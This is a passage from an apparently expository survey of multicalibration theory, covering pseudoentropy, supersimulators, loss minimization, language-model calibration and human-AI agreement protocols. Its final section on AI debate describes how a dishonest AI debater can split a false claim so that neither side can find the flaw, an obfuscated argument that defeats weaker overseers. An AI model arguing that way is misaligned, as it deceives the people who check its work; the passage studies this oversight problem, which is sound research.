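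If h is only multiaccurate, this scaling can fail, because errors that cancelled across the domain may no longer cancel after different inputs are scaled by different factors. *How Global Calibration Strengthens Multiaccuracy* (2025) shows that it is enough for h to be calibrated overall and to pass the multiaccuracy tests after multiplication by the scaling factor, which is never more than 2. These conditions are weaker than full multicalibration and take much less computation to achieve. *Universal Hardness From Masking Channels* (2026) uses a similar combination for functions that take more than two values.

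A function can be hard to predict and still be distinguishable from a coin of fixed bias. Casacuberta and colleagues consider a random function that is 1 with probability 3/4 on inputs whose first bit is 0, and always 1 on the rest. No small circuit predicts it noticeably better than always answering 1, which is right 7/8 of the time. But a test that reads the first bit distinguishes the function from a coin of bias 7/8 with an advantage of 1/16. A multicalibrated partition separates the inputs by their first bit, and the hardcore set then consists of half the inputs whose first bit is 0.

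### Dense models and graphs

The same equation gives a version of the dense model theorem. Given a set S, the 1s are the members of S and the 0s are a separate copy of the whole domain. On each piece where neither is too rare, the tests cannot distinguish the members of S from the members of the copy, so the copy serves as a model of S on that piece. Combining these models in the right proportions recovers the original theorem.

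Dwork and colleagues found in 2023 that three levels of multicalibration correspond to three levels of graph regularity. As before, the predictor is a graph with fractional edges. Multiaccuracy corresponds to the weak regularity of Frieze and Kannan, under which errors in different parts of the graph may cancel. Multicalibration does not allow this cancellation and corresponds to a new, intermediate kind of regularity. Strict multicalibration, in which the worst test is chosen separately at each prediction value, corresponds to Szemerédi's regularity.

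To separate the last two, let a and b be random whole numbers from 1 to 100, and let the outcome occur when a is at least b. The predictor gives the probability a/100. For each k from 1 to 100, one test accepts the cases in which a equals k and b is at most k. This test can detect errors only where the prediction is k/100, which is 1 percent of cases, so no single test finds a total error above 0.005. But within those cases, the test accepts exactly the ones in which the outcome occurs, so a checker that may use a different test for each prediction value finds a total error of about 1/3.

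### Hardness as apparent randomness

In the two-piece example, g is a fixed function, so its value is not random once x is known. But the tests cannot distinguish its values from flips of two biased coins. Theorists call this apparent randomness pseudoentropy.

There are several ways to measure it. Min-entropy depends on the chance of guessing a value correctly. The best guess for the two coins is right 75 percent of the time, which gives log₂(1/0.75), or about 0.42 bits. Shannon entropy is the average number of bits needed to record a value, about 0.72 for these coins. Earlier work had proved separately that each kind of pseudoentropy corresponds to the hardness of a particular task. For min-entropy, the task is to guess the value, and for Shannon entropy it is to produce values with nearly the right probabilities.

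Casacuberta and colleagues derived the min-entropy result from multicalibration. In *Generalized and Unified Equivalences between Hardness and Pseudoentropy*, Hu and Vadhan (2025) proved both results together, along with versions for many other measures. One simulator works for all the measures in a chosen family. It gives the best prediction that an efficient algorithm can make, and is the most random distribution that the tests cannot distinguish from the true values. Both statements are true up to small errors, for tests whose size is fixed before the simulator is built.

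Full multicalibration requires a lot of computation when g can take many values. With eight possible values, a prediction is a list of eight probabilities, and there are about 26 billion such lists even after rounding to multiples of 0.01. Hu and Vadhan proved that the required computation must grow exponentially with the number of values, even for calibrated multiaccuracy with a single, very simple test. They avoid this exponential growth by combining multiaccuracy with only the calibration tests that the chosen entropy measures require, one for each measure. For the common measures, the required computation then grows only polynomially.

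### How many samples an efficient test needs

Suppose one coin is fair and another lands heads with probability 0.51. A single flip distinguishes them with an advantage of 0.01. Now suppose one lamp never flashes and another flashes on 1 percent of days. Observing a lamp for one day also gives an advantage of 0.01. The hybrid argument gives the same bound in both cases, an advantage of at most 0.01k after k observations. But a few hundred days are enough to tell the lamps apart reliably, because a single flash identifies the second lamp, while the coins take about 20,000 flips.

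The squared Hellinger distance between distributions p and q accounts for the difference. It is

½ Σ ( √p(x) − √q(x) )²,

which is about 0.005 for the lamps and 0.00005 for the coins. Up to a constant factor, its inverse is the number of samples needed to distinguish the distributions with a fixed advantage.

That rule assumes unlimited computing power. Marcussen, Putterman and Vadhan proved a version for efficient tests in *Characterizing the Distinguishability of Product Distributions Through Multicalibration* (2025). In their version, the number of samples needed is about the inverse squared Hellinger distance between two stand-in distributions, each of which small circuits cannot distinguish from its original.

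For example, each flip could come with 1,000 extra bits, which are truly random for the fair coin and come from a secure generator with a 128-bit seed for the other coin. With unlimited time, a checker could almost always identify the coin from one sample by trying every seed. To find how many samples an efficient test needs, we can replace the generated bits with random ones. The two sources then differ only in the coin flip, so the test again needs about 20,000 samples.

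In general, a multicalibrated partition provides the stand-ins.

1. Choose one of the two distributions by a fair coin flip and draw a sample x from it. Let g(x) be the probability that x came from the second distribution.
2. Build a multicalibrated partition for g. On each piece, g looks like a coin of fixed bias, so the tests cannot tell which distribution a sample came from once they know its piece.
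3. Define the stand-ins. Each keeps its original's probability of landing in each piece, but within a piece both draw from the same mixture of the two originals.
4. To distinguish the stand-ins, find the piece that each sample belongs to and look up how many times likelier that piece is under the second distribution than under the first. Multiply these ratios over all the samples, and choose the second distribution if the product exceeds 1.

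No test does better on the stand-ins than the one in step 4, because a sample gives no information beyond which piece it lies in. That test does equally well on the originals, because they land in each piece with the same probabilities as the stand-ins.

For k samples, this test is about k/ε⁶ times larger than the circuits that the stand-ins are guaranteed to fool. With ε = 0.1, this factor is about a million times k. Dwork and Tankala used calibrated multiaccuracy to reduce it to about k/ε², or a hundred times k for the same ε. They then removed the gap with a new kind of simulator.

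### Simulators that pass tests larger than themselves

The simulator in the regularity lemma is larger than its tests, but in 2025 Dwork and Tankala showed that every function also has what they call a supersimulator, which passes tests much larger than itself. For every function g from n bits to 0 or 1, every exponent k and every ε, there is a size s such that some simulator of size at most s passes every test of size up to sᵏ with tolerance ε. The size s may depend on g, but it is at most a power of n whose exponent depends only on k and ε.

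To prove the older barrier, Trevisan and colleagues fix a size S and then choose a function g that no simulator of that size can handle. In the new theorem, g comes first and the size can depend on it. The two results are compatible because a circuit somewhat more than n times as large as S can compute the g chosen for the barrier, which makes that circuit a perfect simulator. Each such g therefore rules out some sizes but not others.

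The proof runs the algorithm from the regularity lemma, starting with the constant ½, but lets the tests grow with the simulator. If the current simulator has size s, the algorithm looks for a test of size up to sᵏ that the simulator fails, and the correction raises the simulator's size to about sᵏ. The limit on the number of corrections does not depend on the size of the tests, so with ε = 0.1 there are still fewer than 25. If k is 2, the sizes are roughly n, n², n⁴ and so on, and the exponent stays below 2²⁵, or about 34 million. For k = 100, Dwork and Tankala give an upper limit of n to the power 10³⁰⁰. These bounds are polynomial in n only if ε stays fixed as n grows, and they have no practical use. The construction was implicit in the 2020 theorem on tests that can read the predictor's code.

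A test larger than the simulator can compute the simulator's predictions. A supersimulator is therefore also approximately multicalibrated once its predictions are rounded, and it passes tests that query it on other inputs. In the 2026 version of their work, Dwork and Tankala used supersimulators to study which properties of an unknown function a small circuit can check from a few labelled examples. The properties it can check are essentially those that depend only on the function's averages over the parts of a simple partition.

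The theorem also implies that a predictor's success against tests that use far more computation than it does is not evidence that it is accurate. If no polynomial-size circuit can approximate g, some polynomial-size predictor still passes every test of size up to the hundredth power of its own, although its predictions are far from g. For a completely random function, the constant ½ passes all but exponentially large tests.

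For other functions, the same success is strong evidence. In the earlier population of questions about cliques, the large tests include a chain of checks that a predictor can pass, at a small enough tolerance, only by answering nearly all the questions correctly. A checker who knows only the sizes of the predictor and the tests cannot tell which case applies.

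## Whether ordinary training produces predictors that pass, from 2023

Every algorithm described so far searches for a test that the predictor fails and then corrects the failure. Most predictors in use are trained more simply, by adjusting a model to lower its loss (a penalty for wrong predictions, such as the squared error) without running these tests. Since 2023, theorists have worked out conditions under which a model trained this way still passes them.

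### Using a failed test to lower the loss

As in the regularity lemma, when a predictor fails a test with an advantage of β, correcting the predictor lowers its squared error by at least β². Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks*, noticed that if the predictor and the test are both neural networks, the corrected predictor is one too. If the predictor has n nodes, the simple units that make up a network, and the test has k, the corrected predictor has n + k + 2, where the last two nodes keep the output between 0 and 1. A network that fails the test therefore has a squared error at least β² above the lowest achievable with k + 2 more nodes.

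1. Let L(n) be the lowest loss of any network with n nodes. It lies between 0 and 1, and it never rises with n because a larger network can imitate a smaller one.
2. Call a size n unlucky if k + 2 more nodes would lower L(n) by more than α. Among sizes spaced k + 2 apart, at most 1/α are unlucky, because the drops add up to no more than 1. There are k + 2 such series of sizes, so at most (k + 2)/α sizes are unlucky.
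3. At any other size, take a network whose loss is within ε of L(n). Correcting a failed test can lower its loss by at most α + ε, so no test with k nodes has an advantage above √(α + ε).

The tests can take the prediction as input along with the case, so a network that passes them is multicalibrated. For tests of 100 nodes and α = 0.01, a network with the lowest possible loss passes with tolerance 0.1 at all but 10,200 sizes. A size picked at random below a million has about a 1 percent chance of being one of these exceptions.

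Unlucky sizes can be common. Let the outcome be the majority result of 101 coin flips, and let a model read only n of them. A test that reads one of the other flips has an advantage of about 0.04, however well the model uses its own, so every n up to 100 is unlucky at that tolerance. Błasiok and colleagues use examples of this kind to prove that their bound on the number of unlucky sizes is nearly the best possible for models limited by how many inputs they read. Adding a penalty for size to the loss removes the problem. Suppose the penalty is α/(k + 2) for each node. If the model failed a test by more than √α, adding that test to the model would raise the penalty by α but lower the loss by more than α, so the minimizer passes with tolerance √α. It has at most (k + 2)/α nodes, about the size of the simulator in the regularity lemma.

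The theorem assumes unlimited data and a loss close to the lowest possible. It doesn't cover gradient descent, the method of repeated small adjustments that trains real networks. This gap is serious because no efficient training method can find the network with the lowest loss when the outcomes depend on a secret cryptographic key, as in earlier examples. A model that always predicts 1/2 in such a case fails the test that contains the key.

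The square root also makes "close" a strict condition. Guaranteeing a tolerance of 0.01 requires a loss within 0.0001 of the minimum, even when the network size is not an unlucky one. Błasiok and colleagues warn against concluding that minimizing loss automatically ensures fairness. The theorem guarantees nothing for groups that the recorded features cannot identify, and little for small groups.

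### When relabelling the predictions cannot help

Calibration alone requires a weaker condition. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) considers changes that depend only on the prediction, such as replacing every 0.9 with 1. A predictor is perfectly calibrated exactly when no such change lowers its loss. This holds for the squared error and for the log loss (the negative logarithm of the probability given to what happened), which most neural networks are trained to minimize.

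There is also an approximate version for the squared error. Let s be the smooth calibration error, which allows only tests whose weights change gradually with the prediction, and let G be the most that a gradual relabelling can lower the squared error. Then

s² ≤ G ≤ 2s.

In the exclusive-or example, the predictor that gives 0.1 when the bits agree and 0.9 when they differ has s = 0.04. The inequality puts G between 0.0016 and 0.08. G is 0.01, because relabelling the predictions as 0 and 1 removes all the error.

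Minimizing the loss within a restricted family of models doesn't guarantee calibration. Błasiok and colleagues show this with logistic regression, which fits an S-shaped curve to the data. In their example, half the cases lack the outcome and have a feature x spread evenly from −3 to 1, while the other half have the outcome and x spread evenly from −1 to 3. The true probability is therefore 1/2 when x is between −1 and 1, but the S-curve with the lowest loss keeps rising there and gives about 0.79 at x = 0.9. The constant prediction of 1/2 belongs to the same family and is perfectly calibrated, but its loss is higher.

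A deep network can represent a gradual relabelling with a few extra layers. Błasiok and colleagues suggest, as a heuristic, that developers of the best networks have already made such easy improvements, which would explain why many large networks are calibrated. The relevant loss is the loss on new cases. An earlier generation of image classifiers memorized small training sets, so their training loss was a poor guide to their loss on new cases, and they were badly calibrated. Many language models train on each piece of text only once, which keeps their training loss close to their loss on new text. *L₂-Regularized Empirical Risk Minimization Guarantees Small Smooth Calibration Error* (2025) extends the theory to training that penalizes large weights.

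### Language models and the next k tokens

A language model assigns probabilities to the next token (a short piece of text) and generates text by drawing one token after another. Its training loss is the average log loss per token. Cao and Vempala asked whether a low loss on single tokens makes longer passages realistic. Each of their tests takes as input the beginning of a real document and the next k tokens, which come either from the same document or from the model.

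Suppose a test outputs 1 on ungrammatical passages, which make up 10 percent of the model's continuations and none of the real ones. Its advantage is α = 0.1. The correction multiplies the probability of each ungrammatical passage by e^(−α), or about 0.905, then rescales all the probabilities to sum to 1. Grammatical passages become about 1 percent more likely, which lowers the log loss by about 0.0096 per passage. Overlapping passages can't all be reweighted at once, so the proof cuts the document into separate blocks of k tokens, starting at the point that gives the test the largest advantage. In general, the log loss per token falls by at least α²/(4k). For k = 10 the guarantee is 0.00025 per token, and the gain here is nearly four times that.

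The loss starts at no more than the logarithm of the number of possible tokens, which limits the number of such gains. For 50,000 tokens, k = 10 and a tolerance ε of 0.1, the limit is about 43,000. The rest of the argument follows the one for multicalibration. Cao and Vempala choose a model size at random from a range with ten times as many sizes as could be unlucky, then minimize the loss at that size and again at a slightly larger one. If the larger model lowers the loss by less than ε²/(4k), which happens with probability at least 0.9, the first model passes every test of the permitted size, and nobody has to find or specify a test.

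The theorem concerns recurrent networks, which process text one token at a time, passing a memory from each step to the next. For tests of ℓ nodes, the model needs about k²(ℓ + k)/ε⁴ nodes, however long the documents are. With ℓ = 1,000 and the values above, that is about a billion nodes, ignoring constant factors.

The running time is far worse. To find the probability of one token after a correction, the network has to add up the reweighted probabilities of all possible passages of k tokens. Even with two possible tokens and k = 10, there are 1,024 passages of ten tokens each, so every correction can multiply the running time by about 10,000. The bound on the total time is exponential, with an exponent of about k²/ε². As before, the theorem assumes that training reaches the lowest loss possible within the limits on size, memory and time.

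Some of this computation is unavoidable if factoring is hard. Consider training texts of the form "The prime factors of m are p × q", with large random primes. Their author can write them quickly by choosing the primes first and multiplying. A language model that writes from left to right produces m first and then has to factor it. Under the usual assumption that fast algorithms can factor at most 1 percent of such numbers once the numbers are long enough, a fast model gets at least 99 percent of its completions wrong. A test that multiplies the two factors and compares the result with m distinguishes the model's text from real text almost every time. The theorem still guarantees that some model of moderate size passes, but that model would be too slow to use.

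Passing would also show only that the model's output resembles its training text. If 30 percent of the documents that answer a question give the same wrong answer, a model that passes will give that answer about 30 percent of the time.

### How much correction improves trained models

If training reached such a minimum, a separate multicalibration step would correct almost nothing. Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024), in *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, ran correction algorithms more than 40,000 times on over 1,000 models trained on five tabular datasets about people, on subjects such as income, credit and medical care. They also ran smaller experiments on two image datasets and two text datasets. Each dataset had 10 to 20 overlapping groups, such as women of a certain race or comments that mention Muslims. The main measure was a smoothed calibration error in the group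 where it was largest.

The table compares the 2018 algorithm of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues with isotonic regression, which relabels the predictions with one rising function and ignores groups.

| Model and data | Worst-group error as trained | After the 2018 algorithm | After isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small neural network, medical survey | 0.086 | 0.104 | 0.089 |
| Naive Bayes, medical survey | 0.287 | 0.104 | 0.122 |
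| DistilBERT, online comments | 0.060 | 0.043 | 0.032 |
| ResNet-56, product reviews | 0.094 | 0.047 | 0.078 |

Small neural networks fitted the theory well. Correction improved them by at most about 0.01 on four of the five tables and by 0.03 to 0.07 on the fifth, which held mortgage data. Naive Bayes, a simple method that treats the features as independent, needed a lot of correction, but isotonic regression achieved most of the improvement.

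The results for the larger networks are harder to reconcile with the theory. The 2018 algorithm improved five of the six image and text models, in one case reducing the worst-group error from 0.07 to 0.02. DistilBERT, a small language model, did best with isotonic regression. Such a simple relabelling should not have improved the network if training had already achieved the gains available from relabellings of that kind.

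The measured losses also suggest that training stopped short of the minimum the theorems assume. Jin, Ngo and colleagues (2025), in *Discretization-free Multicalibration through Loss Minimization over Tree Ensembles*, corrected models by fitting small decision trees to the original prediction and the group memberships, solely to lower the squared error. For a network that classifies skin lesions, the squared error fell from 0.226 to 0.148 and the worst-group calibration error from 0.29 to 0.09. For DistilBERT on toxic comments, the squared error fell only from 0.059 to 0.052, but the worst-group calibration error fell from 0.12 to 0.02. A model with little excess loss can therefore still have a large calibration error in some group, as the square root in the theorems allows.

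Jin and colleagues prove that their corrected predictor is multicalibrated if a second round of correction would barely lower the loss. On six tasks, a second round lowered the loss by at most 0.0001. This supports the assumption but doesn't prove it, because the fitting procedure may have missed an improvement. On the skin lesion data, the second round raised the loss slightly.

Correction has drawbacks too. It works best on data the model has not already fitted, which leaves less for training. On the mortgage data, Hansen and colleagues got the lowest worst-group error by holding back 40 percent of the training data, but accuracy fell by about 2 percentage points. On product reviews, accuracy fell from 86.7 to 84.8 percent.

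*MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest trial, which took place at Meta. The method fitted larger collections of trees in several rounds and stopped when the loss on held-out data no longer fell. In live comparisons, it beat Platt scaling, another simple relabelling, on 24 of 27 models. It also lowered the log loss on 88.7 percent of more than 120 models. These figures don't include the size of the improvements, but they show that models in commercial use often fail tests in ways that a modest addition could fix.

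Calibration is harder to check when some outcomes are missing. Suppose a clinic has files on confirmed patients and on a random sample of the public, and knows that 10 percent of people have the disease. If 60 percent of confirmed patients are women, then women with the disease make up 6 percent of the public. If the predictions imply only 4 percent, the test for women has an advantage of 0.02, even though the clinic doesn't know who in the sample is healthy. Futami and Ishida (2026) turned this calculation into a general method in *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration*. They found that models trained on such incomplete labels were often less calibrated than models trained on full ones, but that incomplete labels could still help correct both kinds of model.

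For language models, the argument from loss covers only the first stage of training, on text. Developers then train the model further by rewarding answers that people prefer, and a model can earn that reward without reporting accurate probabilities. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 tested the model before and after this second stage, using multiple-choice exam questions. The average gap between the probability the model gave an answer and how often answers given that probability were right grew from 0.007 to 0.074.

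## Human experts as tests and as partners, from 2023

A doctor's judgement can also serve as a test. Suppose a doctor examines each patient and writes down a number h between 0 and 1 before anyone knows the outcome y. Using h as the weight gives a test with advantage |E[h(y − p(x))]|. If the predictions p(x) are right on average, a large advantage means that the doctor's numbers are correlated with the model's errors.

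When a predictor fails a test, the algorithms in earlier sections correct it by building a copy of the test into it. They cannot copy a doctor, so the corrected predictor needs the doctor's judgement on every new patient. The doctor may also notice things that the records lack, such as how a patient reacts to touch. The judgement h is then not a function of the recorded features x, and no computation on x can reproduce the test.

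### Where radiologists add to eight algorithms

Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, use multicalibration to find the cases where human judgement is most likely to help. They choose a class of models and divide the cases into groups within which the covariance between any model's output and the outcome is at most α in absolute value. Within such a group, the models can do little better than predict the group's average outcome, v, for everyone. The covariance between h and the outcome within the group is E[h(y − v)], which equals the advantage of the doctor's test up to sign.

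For example, suppose half the patients in a group are ill, and a doctor answers yes for 70 percent of the ill and 30 percent of the healthy. The covariance between the doctor's answer and illness is 0.35 − 0.25 = 0.1. Replacing the constant prediction of 0.5 with 0.7 after a yes and 0.3 after a no lowers the squared error from 0.25 to 0.21. Alur and colleagues prove that a formula of this kind has a lower squared error than every model in the class, by at least four times the squared covariance (0.04 here) minus 2α.

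They also prove a converse for models that answer only yes or no. If some model in the class captured everything the doctor knows about the outcome, the covariance within the group would be at most √(α/2), or about 0.022 when α is 0.001. A larger covariance shows that the doctor knows something no model in the class captures, which may be information missing from the records or a pattern in them that is too complicated for the class.

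Their main experiment used eight leading algorithms from a public competition in reading chest X-rays. The task was to recognise atelectasis, a partly or fully collapsed lung, in 500 new X-rays. The majority vote of five radiologists served as the correct answer, and three other radiologists were compared with the algorithms. Overall, neither the algorithms nor the radiologists did clearly better. All eight algorithms answered yes for 148 patients, and the published error rates imply that 106 of these had the condition and 42 did not.

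| Among the 148 patients | Ill patients recognised (of 106) | Healthy patients recognised (of 42) | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every algorithm | 106 | 0 | 106 |
| Radiologist 1 | 89 | 18 | 107 |
| Radiologist 2 | 77 | 20 | 97 |
| Radiologist 3 | 99 | 8 | 107 |

As final verdicts, the first radiologist's answers were hardly better than always saying yes, and the second's were worse. The answers are more useful for estimating how likely a patient is to be ill. Of the patients the first radiologist called ill, 79 percent were ill, compared with 49 percent of those called healthy. Using these two probabilities instead of 72 percent for everyone lowers the squared error from 0.203 to 0.187.

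The radiologists saw only the X-rays, so their contribution reflects a limit of these eight algorithms, not a gap in the records. Part of that contribution may also come from habits that radiologists share, because other radiologists supplied the correct answers. Alur and colleagues found similar results for two of four other conditions but had too few cases to be sure about the remaining two.

A second experiment used an infinite class of models. People looked at photographs of groups who had tried to solve an escape-room puzzle and guessed whether each group had succeeded. The models were decision trees of depth at most five, based on 33 features of the photograph, such as the number of people in it. A predictor multicalibrated for these trees was right 72.2 percent of the time, and the best set of human participants was right 67.3 percent of the time. Yet the human guesses helped predict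 the outcome among photographs that received similar predictions. People who are less accurate than a model can therefore still improve its predictions, though they might not improve those of a model that used the whole photograph.

### Calibrated confidence that misleads a rational user

More often, the model advises and the person decides. In *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2023), Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez proved that a calibrated model can make it impossible for a rational user to decide as well as the available information allows. They call a user rational if higher confidence, whether the user's own or the model's, never makes the user less likely to act.

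The following example works through their proof with specific numbers. A doctor should treat patients whose chance of benefiting exceeds 0.5. The six combinations in the table are equally common, and each entry is the true chance of benefit.

| Model's prediction | Doctor's confidence low | Doctor's confidence medium | Doctor's confidence high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | | 0.8 | 0.2 |
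| 0.8 | | | 0.8 |

The model is calibrated, because each row averages to its prediction. The doctor's confidence is also informative, since the columns average 0.2, 0.5 and 0.6. The best policy is to treat the patients with a chance of 0.8, and it is right 80 percent of the time. But when the prediction is 0.5, this means treating patients about whom the doctor is moderately confident and not those about whom the doctor is highly confident. A rational doctor who treats patients at moderate confidence must also treat them at high confidence, and can be right at most 70 percent of the time.

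Multicalibration with respect to the doctor's confidence fixes this. The doctor first states a confidence, which the model takes as an input. The model's predictions must then be calibrated separately for low, medium and high confidence. In the example, the model would predict 0.2 or 0.8 as appropriate, and the doctor could treat whenever the prediction exceeds 0.5. If multicalibration holds only approximately, some rational policy is still nearly optimal. A weaker condition, called alignment, is enough. It requires that the chance of the outcome never fall when either the doctor's or the model's confidence rises and the other does not fall.

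Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez compared this theory with 15,063 predictions that 471 people had made before and after seeing a model's advice. The scores below are the percent chance that a randomly chosen positive case receives higher confidence than a randomly chosen negative one.

| Task | Largest alignment error | Model alone | Person alone | Person with advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising cities | 0.013 | 84.4 | 79.0 | 84.7 |
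| Dating paintings | 0.058 | 86.7 | 72.7 | 82.0 |
| Detecting sarcasm | 0.224 | 89.9 | 82.5 | 86.5 |
| Guessing incomes | 0.298 | 80.0 | 77.3 | 79.9 |

People with advice beat the model only in the task with the best alignment. But they came closer to matching the model's performance on incomes, where alignment was worst, than on paintings, where it was fairly good. The four tasks differ in many other ways, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of alignment.

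*Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2025) reports a controlled experiment in which 703 people played a card game. Players saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed whether a card drawn from the pile was red. They then saw a calibrated probability from a model and could change their guess. In one group, the experimenters showed too few red cards whenever the pile was redder than the model's probability implied, and too many when it was less red. The players' impressions therefore tended to mislead them about the model's errors.

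When their first guess was not the best one, players in two better-aligned groups switched to the best guess at least 15 percentage points more often than players in the misaligned group. Multicalibrating the model's probabilities with data from 302 of the participants reduced the largest alignment error from 0.20 to 0.12. It raised the rate of best final guesses by only about 2 percentage points, and the evidence of improvement was weak when the first guess was not the best one.

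### Reaching agreement by exchanging predictions

A doctor and a model can also respond to each other's estimates. In an example from Collina and colleagues, the model first estimates a patient's risk of sepsis at 10 percent, and the doctor says 95 percent. Their next estimates are 35, 68 and 65 percent, and they settle on 65. Neither has to explain the evidence behind an estimate, which may be thousands of measurements for the model and a vague impression for the doctor.

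The theory of such conversations began with a theorem that Robert Aumann published in 1976. If two coherent reasoners start with the same probabilities (a common prior) and then learn different things, their current estimates must be equal whenever those estimates are common knowledge. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) explains that common knowledge means each knows the other's estimate, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on without end. *Delta-Epsilon-Common Knowledge and Quantitative Agreement Theorems* (2026) shows that when the estimates are only approximately common knowledge, the difference between them is still bounded.

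Aaronson showed in *The Complexity of Agreement* that if two reasoners with a common prior take turns announcing their current estimates, at most 1/(ε²δ) messages bring them within ε of each other with probability at least 1 − δ. For ε = δ = 0.1, that is 1,000 messages, however much each of them knows. The calculations are much harder than the communication. Aaronson's method for reasoners with limited computing power takes time exponential in 1/ε⁶, and 1/ε⁶ is a million when ε is 0.1. A common prior is also a strong assumption. Without one, the bound in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2025) includes a term that grows with the number of possible states of the world.

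*Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) replaces the assumptions of a common prior and perfect reasoning with calibration. A party is conversation calibrated if, in every round and for every pair of estimates u and v, the outcome occurs in a fraction v of the cases where the party gives v just after the other party gave u. This is multicalibration with groups defined by the other party's last statement. With ten possible estimates (0.1, 0.2, ..., 1), there are 100 pairs to check in each round. A perfect reasoner would be calibrated on every possible conversation, and there are 10 billion possible conversations of ten statements.

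The proof that the parties soon agree uses squared error.

1. Take the patients for whom the model gave 0.4 and the doctor replied with 0.7. Because the doctor is conversation calibrated, 70 percent of them develop sepsis.
2. As with the corrections in earlier sections, replacing 0.4 with 0.7 lowers the squared error on these patients by the square of the change, 0.09.
3. If the parties still differ by more than ε on at least a fraction δ of all patients, the round lowers the average squared error by more than ε²δ.
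4. The average squared error can fall by at most 1 in total, so there are at most 1/(ε²δ) such rounds.

This matches Aaronson's bound, and his proof uses the same kind of calculation. If the first predictions have a squared error of at most 0.25, the limit of 1,000 rounds falls to 250. Long conversations also greatly improve the predictions, since each round with many disagreements reduces the error.

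Collina and colleagues give an efficient algorithm that makes any existing model conversation-calibrated, whoever its partner is. The guarantee takes effect after about 1/(ε⁶δ³) cases, which is a billion for ε = δ = 0.1, ignoring constant factors. This worst-case bound holds even if an adversary chooses the patients.

Doctors who would rather not state probabilities can name the treatment they prefer, and the model can return the treatment its predictions favour. The exchange ends when each side's choice is within ε of the best by the other's estimates. If both are calibrated for each pair of successive recommendations, they agree on all but a fraction δ of patients within about 1/(εδ) rounds, or 100 in the example. This limit does not depend on how many medical outcomes the predictions cover.

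### When agreement is as good as sharing everything

Agreement improves accuracy, but the parties may still miss what they could learn by combining their information. In the exclusive-or example, a person who sees one bit and a model given the other immediately agree on 1/2, and neither bit can be inferred from their estimates.

Conversation works better when the outcome has probability (a + b)/2. Someone who sees that a is 1 estimates 0.75. A partner who sees that b is 0 can infer a from this estimate and reply with 0.5, the correct probability given both bits.

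Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner (2021), in *Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals*, give a condition that separates the two cases. The two parties' signals are substitutes if, whatever the conversation has revealed, learning one party's signal is worth no more to someone who already has the other's than to someone who doesn't. Under this condition, two perfect reasoners who nearly agree are close to the probability they would reach by sharing everything. The exclusive-or violates the condition because learning *a* does not reduce the squared error for someone who doesn't know *b*, but reduces it by 0.25 for someone who does.

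Collina, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Collaborative Prediction*, avoid assumptions about the information by comparing the final predictions with a weaker benchmark, the best rule in some class that can use both parties' features. They require that whenever a rule in this class beats the best constant prediction, a rule that uses only one party's features does too. Weighted sums meet this condition because a sum over all the features splits into one part for each party, and if the sum correlates with the outcome, at least one part must too.

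Each party must also have no swap regret in the conversation, meaning that among cases with the same last two statements, no rule based on the party's own features would do better than its current prediction. The parties then reach a round where they nearly agree and neither can noticeably improve the predictions alone. If a joint rule could beat the agreed prediction on some group of cases that share it, then by the condition one party alone could also beat it there, which contradicts this. The final predictions are therefore at least about as accurate as the best weighted sum of everyone's features. In the exclusive-or example this guarantees very little, since no weighted sum beats 1/2.

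The exchange is necessary. Collina and colleagues construct a case in which the best predictions from each party's features, and from all the features together, are weighted sums of those features, yet no formula that combines the two parties' first predictions matches the best prediction from all the features. They also cite a theorem of Peng, Garg and Kleinberg that any fixed formula for combining two predictions sometimes does worse than the less accurate of the two, unless it always follows the same party.

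### How well people fit the assumptions

People meet the assumption about rational users fairly well. In both the card game and the earlier data, higher confidence from the model raised people's own confidence on average. But people don't seem to reason perfectly. In Aaronson's example, Bob gives useful quantum computers a 5 percent chance by 2050, and Alice hears this and says 90 percent. If both reasoned perfectly from a common prior, Alice should expect Bob's next estimate to average 90 percent. In real arguments, few people expect their opponents to change their minds that much.

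Conversation calibration is a weaker requirement, and anyone with a record of statements and outcomes can check it. But people can learn to meet it only if they see many outcomes, and the theory assumes that they report their estimates honestly. Both papers on it are theoretical, so they provide no evidence that doctors satisfy it. Collina and colleagues describe the results of human-AI teams as mixed, and note that a model's explanations sometimes mislead its users.

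The algorithm can calibrate the model's replies but not the doctor's. Suppose a doctor tends to answer 0.9 when the model gives 0.4, and 60 percent of those patients develop sepsis. The doctor is right to raise the estimate but raises it too far, making the squared error 0.05 higher than the model's. A program that had learned this habit could treat the doctor's 0.9 as 0.6, which would make the error 0.04 lower than the model's.

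## Weaker systems checking stronger ones, 2022 to 2026

Some work by AI systems, such as a long proof or a change to a large program, is hard to grade even after it is finished, unlike a prediction of sepsis, which a doctor can check by waiting. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed judging such work through a debate between two AI systems. One system defends an answer by splitting it into smaller claims, the other picks a claim to attack, and they repeat this until a person can check the claim that remains. In a dispute about a program, the last claim might be that a company's servers use a particular version of a library.

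### Flaws that neither side can find

Beth Barnes described a weakness of this method in 2020, after it had appeared in experiments. A dishonest debater can split a false claim into parts so that both sides know one of them is false but neither can find out which.

Suppose a number x is the product of two large secret primes, and a dishonest debater claims that x is prime. Both debaters can tell from fast tests that it is not. The dishonest debater divides the numbers from 2 to √x into four ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor of x. Exactly one of these four claims is false, but finding it would be a step towards factoring x. An opponent who picks a range at random is wrong three times in four, and the dishonest debater then splits the chosen range again. After ten rounds, the opponent has about one chance in a million of having picked the range with the factor every time.

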